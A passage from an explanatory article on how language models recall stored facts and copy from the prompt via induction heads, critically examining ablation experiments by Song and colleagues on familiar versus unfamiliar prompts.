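# Memorised facts and copying mechanisms: how language models handle familiar and unfamiliar prompts

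## How language models recall facts and how they copy from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It writes by adding one piece after another. When the next piece is a fact, the model can get it from the prompt or from its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Given "The capital of Hungary is", a good model outputs "Budapest", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, because its weights store the fact. Given "The capital of Plimia is Dorvo. The capital of Plimia is", it has to copy the answer from the prompt, because Plimia is an invented country and the weights contain nothing about it. Researchers have traced both mechanisms in some detail. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) proposed that models rely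 on stored facts for familiar prompts and add copying for unfamiliar ones.

### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and Llama-3-8B, a more recent open-weight model from Meta, has 32.

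Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward part (often "MLP" in the literature) works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Both add to it, so that the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the attention contribution and $m$ the feed-forward contribution. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, its logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can work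 out roughly how much each component added to the logit of a given answer.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Llama-3-8B has 32 in each layer, 1,024 in all. If $X$ is the table of current vectors, one row per token, a single head computes

$$\text{output} = A\,X W_{OV}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right).$$

The product $X W_{QK} X^{\top}$ gives a score to every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the head's internal width, keeps the scores in a manageable range. $M$ sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no position receives information from the text after it. Softmax then turns each row into non-negative weights that sum to one. The entry $A_{t,s}$ is the share of position $t$'s attention that goes to position $s$.

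The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ thus determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes to the residual stream from them. If the attention row for "is" puts 0.9 on "Hungary" and 0.1 on "The", the head multiplies the vectors at those two positions by $W_{OV}$, then adds 0.9 times the first result and 0.1 times the second to the residual stream at "is".

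A feed-forward layer multiplies a position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One common interpretation is that the layer acts as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern, such as "this token ends the name of a certain country", and the second adds whatever training has associated with that pattern. Elhage and colleagues note that feed-forward layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, so they could store many such associations.

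### Recalling a fact

In the example about Hungary, "Hungary" is the subject, "the capital of" is the relation and "Budapest" is the attribute. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, use the term "canonical picture" for the usual account of how the model gets from the subject and relation to the attribute. In this account, the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers add many things associated with the country to the vector for "Hungary", such as its language, its main river, its currency and Budapest. Meanwhile, the final position, "is", takes in the relation from the words "the capital of". In later layers, attention heads at "is" attend to "Hungary" and carry over the attribute that fits the relation, which raises the logit of "Budapest".

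Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found the first of these steps using a method they called causal tracing. They ran the largest GPT-2 three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they left the prompt unaltered and the model predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" fell. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much the probability recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to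 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for the attention contribution. Attention mattered more at a second site, in the upper layers at the end of the prompt.

If restoring a vector brings the answer back, the vector must carry something the answer depends on, but this does not show how the fact got there or how it is passed on. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) therefore cut connections instead of restoring vectors. They studied GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answers correctly. To see what the subject's vector contains, they converted it into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of tokens found in those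 paragraphs rises through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward updates at the subject reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and the effect came in earlier layers, which fits the idea that information about the relation reaches the final position first. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top-ranked token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward output. The attention heads select the answer from among many candidates, since it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before a head raised it to first place.

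Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights mapped the subject to the attribute. Attention heads therefore hold part of the stored knowledge, so experiments that remove heads may also remove facts.

Later work has kept the outline of this account but complicated nearly all of its details. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that the model Pythia-2.8b recalls a fact by adding several weak contributions rather than through a single extraction step. Applied to the Hungarian example, some heads attend to the subject and promote anything Hungarian. Others attend to the relation and promote capital cities in general, including London, Rome and Canberra, with little influence from which country the prompt names. A third group does both, and feed-forward layers also promote capitals. The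 model answers "Budapest" because it is the token that all of these components promote. The subject heads promote associated tokens even when the relation makes them irrelevant. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one of them still promotes "basketball". For facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar sum in four open-weight models, with one route through the subject's tokens and another in which the final position reads the date directly.

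The pattern also appears outside GPT-2 and its relatives. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports an early site at the subject and a late one at the end of the prompt in every text-only model tested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the two sites in all four of its models, some of which do not generate text from left to right. However, the component most involved at the early site may vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in the GPT and Llama families, but found that early attention layers contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence for the Qwen result is mixed, because severing those attention layers barely changed the outcome and only a less precise intervention agreed with the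 first measurement. Still, the claim that feed-forward layers store the facts is only an approximation for some model families.

A fact also has no single fixed location in the model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) applied causal tracing to the location of the Eiffel Tower and got layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the attribute. For most facts, the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative set, deeper and longer, also worked when the researchers blocked the first. A model with such alternatives can lose a component and still answer.

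### Copying from the prompt

Elhage and colleagues worked out the copying mechanism in very small transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. If token A is followed by B in a text and A later appears again, as in A B C A, the useful guess for the next token is B.

A single attention layer cannot make this guess in a general way. A head at the second A can compare A with each earlier token and so find the first A. But the vector at B contains only B, not the token before it. A one-layer model instead learns a crude table of statistics about which tokens tend to go together. For example, if a head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

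With two layers, two heads can cooperate. In the first layer a previous-token head attends, at every position, to the position just before, and writes the identity of that token into the stream. The vector at B now says "B" and also "preceded by A". In the second layer the induction head compares the current token with these labels, not with the tokens themselves:

| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, A? |
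|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

The only match is at position 2, so the induction head attends to B. Its output-value matrix then copies information from that position into the stream in a form that raises B's logit. If no label matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing to the stream.

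In symbols, write $e_t$ for the vector of the token at position $t$. The previous-token head has placed a version of $e_{s-1}$ at position $s$, and the induction head's score for attending from $t$ to $s$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \lambda\; e_t \cdot e_{s-1},$$

with $\lambda$ a positive constant. The product of a vector with itself is large, and the product of two unrelated vectors is close to zero. The score is therefore high exactly where the token before $s$ equals the current token, whichever token that is. Song and colleagues looked for this in the weights of pretrained models and found it: when they multiplied the matrices of previous-token heads and induction heads, the entries on the diagonal, which pair like with like, stood out.

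The circuit works on nonsense because its weights test whether tokens are the same and have no entry for any particular A or B, so it can complete a pair it has never seen before. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random vocabulary tokens repeated three times, which they describe as "totally off distribution", and the induction heads attended to the right places. The circuit does rely on repetition in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that, on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with induction heads does better on the later tokens of "Dursleys" and worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always led to "Dursley".

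Olsson and colleagues also gave the definition of an induction head now in general use. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They suspected that the same heads also complete patterns whose parts are similar but not identical, which would make them a main mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt with no change to the weights. Removing these heads from small models weakened that ability, but the evidence for large models was correlational.

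### Scoring heads for induction

The prefix-matching score turns the first half of the definition into a number. Take a block of $L$ random tokens and write it out twice. For each position $t$ in the second copy, the same token stands at $t-L$, and the token that followed it stands at $t-L+1$. The score is the average attention that goes there:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L} A_{t,\;t-L+1},$$

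averaged again over many random blocks. With the block A B C the prompt is A B C A B C. At position 4 (A) the target is position 2 (B), at position 5 (B) it is position 3 (C), and at position 6 (C) it is position 4 (A). A head that gives these targets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything available gives them 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 and scores 0.21. On realistic lengths the gap is much wider: with the blocks of 25 tokens that Song and colleagues used, an even spread scores about 0.03.

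Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, some thirty of them, scored 0.3 or more, and the highest reached 0.98. There is no natural cut-off. Crosbie and Shutova took the top 1% or 3% of heads, while Song and colleagues took the top 50 in most of their experiments. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is almost 5%, so their list presumably includes some heads that show the pattern only weakly. The score also measures behaviour on only one artificial input, and a high-scoring head may do other things on ordinary text. Crosbie and Shutova call the score a proxy and say that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

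### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A familiar, or in-distribution, prompt is of a kind that was common in the model's training data. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, prompt is of a kind that was very rare or absent there. With artificial data, researchers can define the difference exactly, because they can write down both the probability distribution that generates the training sequences and the different one that generates the test sequences. Nobody can do this for much of the web, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematical description of out-of-distribution data for natural language "remains elusive".

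Whether a prompt is familiar depends on which prompts count as the same kind, and that is a judgement. Checking for exact matches is not enough, because most prompts of any length are new word for word, yet a new sentence that ends in "the capital of Hungary is" is plainly familiar. A prompt can also be familiar in one respect and unfamiliar in another. If the categories in the list "football is sport, rose is plant" are replaced with "@%" and "!&", the labels become unfamiliar, but "football", "rose" and the layout of the list remain familiar. Even the random tokens of the prefix-matching test have something in common with web pages, which also contain repeated text very often.

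Researchers mostly build unfamiliar prompts on purpose. Song and colleagues list three ways: change the length or statistics of the strings, replace parts of the text with false statements or unnatural symbols, or construct tasks from chains of deductive rules. A symbolised prompt, such as the list with "@%" and "!&", is an example of the second. Researchers usually infer from how odd such a prompt looks that it was rare in training. For the few models with public training data, such as the Pythia family, they could count how often it occurred.

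### Removing a component

In ablation, researchers disable a component of a model and run a task again to find out whether the model needs that component for the task. Zero ablation sets the component's contribution to zero. Song and colleagues do this by filling a head's attention matrix $A$ with zeros. This can disrupt later layers even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task, because those layers received some output from it throughout training.

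Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a large body of other text. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes whatever depended on the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova computed this average from 500 samples of 3,000 tokens each, assembled from a public collection of English sentences.

Deleting dozens of heads is likely to do some damage whichever heads they are, so the control is to delete the same number at random. Song and colleagues compared accuracy after removing induction heads with the average accuracy after removing each of five random sets. Only the difference between the two is evidence about induction. Crosbie and Shutova also drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. A head in an early layer feeds into every layer above it, so if the two groups came from different layers, a difference in accuracy could reflect the heads'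 depth rather than their function.

A small drop in performance after ablation is harder to interpret than a large one. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other components took over when researchers disabled the main ones, so a model may have been using a head even if removing it does little harm. A large drop is also ambiguous, because the head may have mattered for something other than copying. Crosbie and Shutova addressed this by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier, similar ones. If this does about as much harm as removing the whole head, the task probably depended on the induction pattern itself.

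## The hypothesis and the experiment that suggested it

Song and colleagues removed the induction heads from eight open-weight language models and tested the models on two versions of the same tasks. When the prompts used ordinary names and category words, the models did about as well as before. When arbitrary symbols replaced these words, accuracy fell significantly more than it did when the researchers removed random heads instead. One possible explanation, they write, is that models "rely on memorized facts" for familiar prompts but use both memorised facts and induction heads for unfamiliar ones.

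That sentence is the whole hypothesis, and Song and colleagues offered it to interpret a result they already had. Most of their paper is about how two attention layers work together to copy, in a two-layer model they trained and in pretrained models, whose copying heads communicate through a shared subspace. They published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2025, six months after the first preprint. They have since repeated the hypothesis with varying confidence. In a blog post that month, Zhong called it "a likely picture" of how models solve language tasks. In a March poster, Song and colleagues attributed the results on ordinary prompts to "likely memorization". On the slides for a May talk, *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, Zhong (2025) wrote only "memorization". All three present the same experiments.

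### Removing heads on three language tasks

The eight models have between 7 and 11 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B, Falcon2-11B, OLMo-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma2-9B. Song and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model, then gave it 100 prompts per task. For the control, they drew five random sets of 50 heads from the whole model. Fifty heads are about 5% of the total in Llama3-8B but only 2.6% of the 1,920 in Falcon2-11B.

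The prompts below are theirs, with the longer ones shortened.

| Task | Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy copying | Plain | bear snake fox poppy plate BEAR SNAKE FOX POPPY | PLATE |
| Indirect object identification | Plain | Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to | Matthew |
| Indirect object identification | Symbolised | `Then, &^ and #$ went to the station. &^ gave a basketball to` | `#$` |
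| Classification by example | Plain | baseball is sport, celery is plant, sheep is animal, … lettuce is | plant |
| Classification by example | Symbolised | `baseball is $#, celery is !%, sheep is &*, … lettuce is` | `!%` |

In the full version of fuzzy copying, the prompt lists ten words in lower case and repeats the first eight in capitals, and the model has to supply the last two. The copying is "fuzzy" because "BEAR" and "bear" are different tokens, so a head that matches only identical tokens cannot link them. This task has no symbolised version, so it cannot show whether the model handles familiar and unfamiliar prompts differently.

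Indirect object identification is a standard test in research on how language models work internally. The indirect object is the person who receives something, here Matthew. To answer correctly, the model must assign a higher probability to the name that has appeared once than to the name that has appeared twice. The symbolised version replaces both names with symbols and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

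The classification prompt gives the model twenty objects with their categories, then another object to classify. When the labels are symbols, the model has to infer from the examples that `!%` stands for plants. The sample prompt that Song and colleagues print in full lists volleyball twice among its twenty examples, so objects can repeat. If they drew the final object from the same pool, it will sometimes also be among the examples, and the model could then copy its symbol without classifying the object.

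They scored these last two tasks as multiple choice. A model got a prompt right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives, which were one other name in one task and two other categories in the other. Guessing would score 1/2 and 1/3, respectively. In fuzzy copying, however, the model had to produce every token of both missing words.

Zhong gives the accuracies of six of the models before the removal of any heads:

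| Model | Names, plain | Names, symbolised | Categories, plain | Categories, symbolised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Falcon-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-7B | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Falcon2-11B | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8B | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |

Song and colleagues plot the models' accuracy after removal and describe them as "very robust to IH [induction head] removal" on plain prompts. On symbolised prompts, removing induction heads lowers accuracy significantly more than removing random heads. They also tested fuzzy copying on the Pythia family, eight models of different sizes trained on the same data. At every size, from 36 million to 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell consistently as they removed more induction heads.

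The perfect scores on plain prompts make the main contrast hard to interpret. Suppose a model gives "Matthew" a probability of 0.7 and "Anna" 0.01. If removing induction heads cuts the probability of "Matthew" to 0.1, the model has lost most of its confidence but still counts as right. On a symbolised prompt, the same model might start with 0.3 for the right symbol and 0.2 for the wrong one, and a much smaller loss would make its answer wrong. Removing the heads could therefore damage the model's predictions as much on plain prompts as on symbolised ones, but lower accuracy only on the latter. Song and colleagues also recorded the average probability of the right answer, which is a better measure here, but they base the hypothesis on accuracy.

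Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B have the opposite problem on symbolised categories, where their accuracy starts at 0.45, only 12 points above guessing, and has little room to fall. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about five points, so a drop of 12 points would be hard to tell from noise. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the other models.

The random control may also be too mild. Song and colleagues drew the random heads from all layers, but induction heads tend to cluster. The ten induction heads they list in Falcon-7B for a related experiment are all in layer 5. Removing many heads from one layer may hurt performance more than removing the same number from across the network, whatever those heads do. This alone would not explain why scores on the plain prompts did not drop, but it might when combined with the perfect starting scores.

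It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the choice of symbols. The symbolised prompts as a whole were surely new to the models, but Zhong points out that training data mix ordinary language with mathematical expressions, code and HTML, where characters like `&`, `$` and `%` are common. A model could take `&^` for code and so lack the clue that the sentence is about two people. Invented names such as "Dorvo" would be just as new but would still look like names. If removing induction heads did as much harm with invented names as with symbols, the case for unfamiliarity as the cause would be much stronger.

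### Removing heads on maths problems

Song and colleagues also tested three models on GSM8K, a widely used collection of school maths problems. In one problem, Jerry cuts up 8 pine trees, 3 maples and 4 walnuts. Each pine makes 80 logs, each maple 60 and each walnut 100, and the task is to find the total. In the worked solution, the three kinds of tree give 640, 180 and 400 logs, which add up to 1,220. Each prompt contained ten problems with worked solutions like this, followed by a new problem. This is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model has to write out its steps before giving the answer.

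They built a second set, GSM8K-rand, as an unfamiliar counterpart to GSM8K. They turned 12 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with random numbers of one to three digits and symbols from a pool of 40. For example, Jerry becomes `&*` and the pine becomes `$@`, while the reasoning stays the same. They used 100 test problems for GSM8K and scored GSM8K-rand in the same way. They removed up to 250 of the 5,120 heads in each of the two models with 70 billion parameters, the same share as 50 of 1,024 in Llama2-7B.

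The table gives the fraction of problems each model solved. The figures for random heads are averages over five picks.

| Model | Heads removed | GSM8K, without induction heads | GSM8K, without random heads | GSM8K-rand, without induction heads | GSM8K-rand, without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
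| | 30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| | 40 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| | 50 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Llama2-70B | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | 50 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| | 100 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| | 150 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| | 200 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| | 250 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-70B | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| | 50 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
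| | 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| | 150 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| | 200 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| | 250 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Models depend on induction heads even for familiar maths problems. Removing 250 of these heads lowers Llama2-70B's score on GSM8K from 0.59 to 0.01, while removing 250 random heads lowers it only to 0.50. This should not happen if models solve familiar problems from memorised facts alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the model needs to copy its intermediate results into later steps. In Jerry's case, the final sum uses 640, 180 and 400, which appear only in the text the model has just written. This explanation is sensible, but it attributes the dependence to the need to copy, not to the unfamiliarity of the prompt.

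The difference between the two sets varies by model. Llama3-70B fits the hypothesis well with 150 heads removed. It still solves 0.86 of the familiar problems but only 0.61 of the symbolised ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.98 in the control. The gap remains at 200 heads, but at 250 both scores are 0.51. With only 100 heads removed, the model's performance doesn't drop on either set, presumably because enough other heads can still do the same job.

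Llama2-70B shows the opposite pattern. With 100 heads removed, it solves 0.21 of the familiar problems and 0.53 of the symbolised ones, which are 31 and 27 points below the control respectively. It keeps 40% of its control accuracy on the familiar problems and 66% on the symbolised ones, and the share it keeps is smaller on the familiar problems at every level of removal in the table. From 200 heads onwards, however, the loss in points is larger on the symbolised problems, so which set is affected more depends partly on the measure. Llama2-7B adds little evidence because it solved only 11 of 100 familiar problems to begin with.

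The choice of templates makes all these comparisons less reliable. Song and colleagues took the 12 templates from problems that Llama2-7B had answered correctly, so that accuracy would start higher and any decline would be easier to see. As a result, the "unfamiliar" set is easier for all three models. Llama2-70B, for example, starts at 0.87 on the symbolised problems and 0.59 on the ordinary ones. Harder problems probably take more steps and give the model more to copy, so removing induction heads would hurt accuracy more on the familiar set for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The reversal in Llama2-70B is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The original 12 problems, with their names and objects unchanged, would have made a much better comparison.

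The 100 test problems are also built from only twelve templates, with about eight variants of each, so they provide weaker evidence about unfamiliar maths in general than 100 separate problems would. Each prompt also contains ten filled-in templates as examples. Song and colleagues do not specify whether the test problem can share a template with one of these examples. If it can, the model could follow the worked solution line by line, which would itself be a form of copying.

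An answer counts only if it follows a row of hash marks, as it does in the ten examples. A model that cannot copy this format scores zero even if its arithmetic is right, so some of the drop to 0.01 may reflect lost formatting. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop. For the first version of the paper, Song and colleagues scored Llama2-70B on the first number in its output and still found a significant drop on GSM8K.

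The hypothesis could still hold if GSM8K counts as unfamiliar. In that first version, Song and colleagues suggest that the individual sums are probably in-distribution while the way a problem combines them may not be. They may be right, but researchers would then need a way to identify unfamiliar prompts before removing any heads. If they classify GSM8K as unfamiliar because it depends on induction heads, no result could count against the hypothesis.

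### Four predictions

If the hypothesis is right, four things should follow:

1. Removing induction heads harms unfamiliar prompts more than familiar ones.
2. Removing stored knowledge harms both kinds of prompt.
3. Models answer familiar prompts by recall.
4. Whether a prompt is unfamiliar decides which mechanism a model uses, and whether the answer has to be copied does not.

The prediction about induction heads restates the result that led Song and colleagues to the hypothesis, so their language tasks do not provide an independent test of it, although other models and tasks can. Their own evidence on maths is mixed.

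The prediction about stored knowledge comes from the word "combined". To label lettuce `!%`, a model has to learn from the prompt that `!%` goes with celery and kale. It also has to know that lettuce belongs with celery and kale, which is not in the prompt. If researchers could delete that knowledge from the weights, the model should fail whether the label is "plant" or `!%`. Removing induction heads should therefore harm mostly unfamiliar prompts, while removing stored knowledge should harm both kinds. A double dissociation, where removing induction heads harmed only unfamiliar prompts and removing knowledge harmed only familiar ones, would contradict the hypothesis, because it would suggest that models handle unfamiliar prompts by copying alone.

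Prediction 3 is about where the answer comes from, and removing induction heads cannot establish that. If a model still answers correctly without those 50 heads, it may have recalled the answer or copied it with other heads. To confirm recall, researchers have to trace the answer back to the weights, as Geva and colleagues did.

Prediction 4 is the hardest to test, because unfamiliar prompts tend to be ones whose answers a model has to copy. The two properties can come apart, however:

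| | The weights contain the answer | Only the prompt contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompt | The capital of Hungary is | Anna gave a basketball to |
| Unfamiliar prompt | `@% Hungary @% capital @%` | `&^ gave a basketball to` |

(The two basketball prompts are short for the full versions above, which have both names or both symbols in the first sentence.) If models need induction heads for unfamiliar prompts, they should need them for both prompts in the bottom row. If they need them for copying, they should need them for both prompts in the right-hand column. The two accounts give the same prediction for the capital of Hungary in plain English and for the symbolised basketball, but different predictions for the other two prompts.

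### Familiar prompts with answers that no model can recall

One of those two, the plain sentence about Anna and Matthew, is already in the experiment. The prompt is familiar, so the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer it from memorised facts, but nothing in the weights connects this Anna with this Matthew. If the first sentence had been about Anna and Peter, the right answer would have been Peter, so the model can find the name only in the prompt.

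Stored knowledge does help, because the model has learned that Anna and Matthew are names and that people usually give things to somebody else. It helps a lot with multiple-choice scoring, where a model only has to rule out Anna as the recipient to get the prompt right. But the model still has to use the prompt to identify Anna as the giver. If "memorized facts" were broadened to include such general knowledge, the phrase would apply to practically every prompt, including symbolised ones, and would no longer explain why the two versions differ.

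*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) shows how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, can solve this task without recalling the name. In the example, duplicate-token heads at the second "Anna" attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the name mover heads away from both mentions of Anna. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, Matthew, and copy it to the output.

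Induction heads appear in this circuit, but like the duplicate-token heads, they help to detect the repeated name. A later study of the circuit on altered prompts, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), describes the roles in the same way. So a model could lose its induction heads, detect the repetition with its duplicate-token heads and still copy "Matthew". That would produce the robustness that Song and colleagues observed, without any recall of the answer. GPT-2 small is much smaller and older than the eight models they tested, and the larger ones may solve the task differently. But the circuit shows that recall is not the only explanation for their result, and it is not a plausible one for this task.

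The same task offers some support for the idea that unfamiliarity matters. The model has to take its answer from the prompt in both versions, but losing induction heads markedly reduced performance only on the symbolised one. If models needed induction heads whenever they had to copy, performance on the plain version should have dropped too. Perhaps models copy in both cases but with different heads, using ones that specialise in names for Anna and Matthew and falling back on induction heads for `&^` and `#$`. The contrast would then be between two ways of copying and have little to do with recall.

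Classification by example fits the hypothesis much better. A model that has memorised that lettuce is a plant can answer the plain prompt from that fact. Because the scoring compares only "plant", "sport" and "animal", the model could answer correctly without using any of the twenty examples. When symbols replace the labels, it needs both the fact and the examples, which is the combination that Song and colleagues propose.

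However, symbolising this task both makes the prompt unfamiliar and replaces a label that the model could have recalled with one that it can only get from the prompt. Either change could explain why the model now needs its induction heads. Separating them would require the remaining kind of prompt in the table, an odd-looking question whose answer is in the weights, but Song and colleagues used no such task. If models without induction heads could still give the capital of Hungary when the question was wrapped in symbols, that would suggest that the need to copy is the cause. If they failed much more often than models with randomly chosen heads removed, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

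## What happens when copying heads are removed in other models and tasks

Other researchers have removed induction heads from some of the models that Song and colleagues tested and from several others, using different tasks. Accuracy usually falls sharply with random tokens and invented patterns, which matches the first prediction. It usually falls less with ordinary words and labels. The hypothesis predicts this too, but the experiments also suggest explanations that do not involve memorised facts, because models have a second set of heads that copy whole words, and some heads take over when others are removed.

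### Invented patterns and random tokens

Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This meant removing about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, and 23 or 69 in the larger InternLM2-20B. They invented tasks that the models could not answer from what they had memorised in training. In Repetition, the prompt labels strings such as "P L P L" as "Foo" and random strings such as "D Y P A" as "Bar", and the model has to label a new string. The "Foo" strings in Recursion end with the same letter three times ("V D D D"), and those in Centre-embedding are symmetrical ("X B V B X"). In the word tasks, "Foo" might mean a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. A harder version adds two more labels for the crossed pairs, such as a fruit followed by a profession.

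Without examples in the prompt, both models score close to chance. The table shows Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy with ten examples (twenty for the four-label task).

| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% induction pattern blocked | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
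| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Removing ten of 1,024 heads brings accuracy on Repetition most of the way down to chance. Blocking only the heads' induction pattern (the attention-knockout check) does nearly as much harm as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it does more. When 3% of that model's heads are affected, accuracy on Repetition falls from 88.1% to 72.5% if the heads are removed and to 61.2% if only their induction pattern is blocked.

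The letter tasks may exaggerate how much models depend on these heads, because detecting a repeated string is close to the definition of induction. The word pairs avoid this problem. In the two-label version, Crosbie and Shutova also excluded examples that shared a word with the pair to be labelled, so that the model could not copy the label of a partial match. They found that at the end of "grape", one high-scoring head attended to words that had followed other fruits, so induction heads can match by category as well as by exact token.

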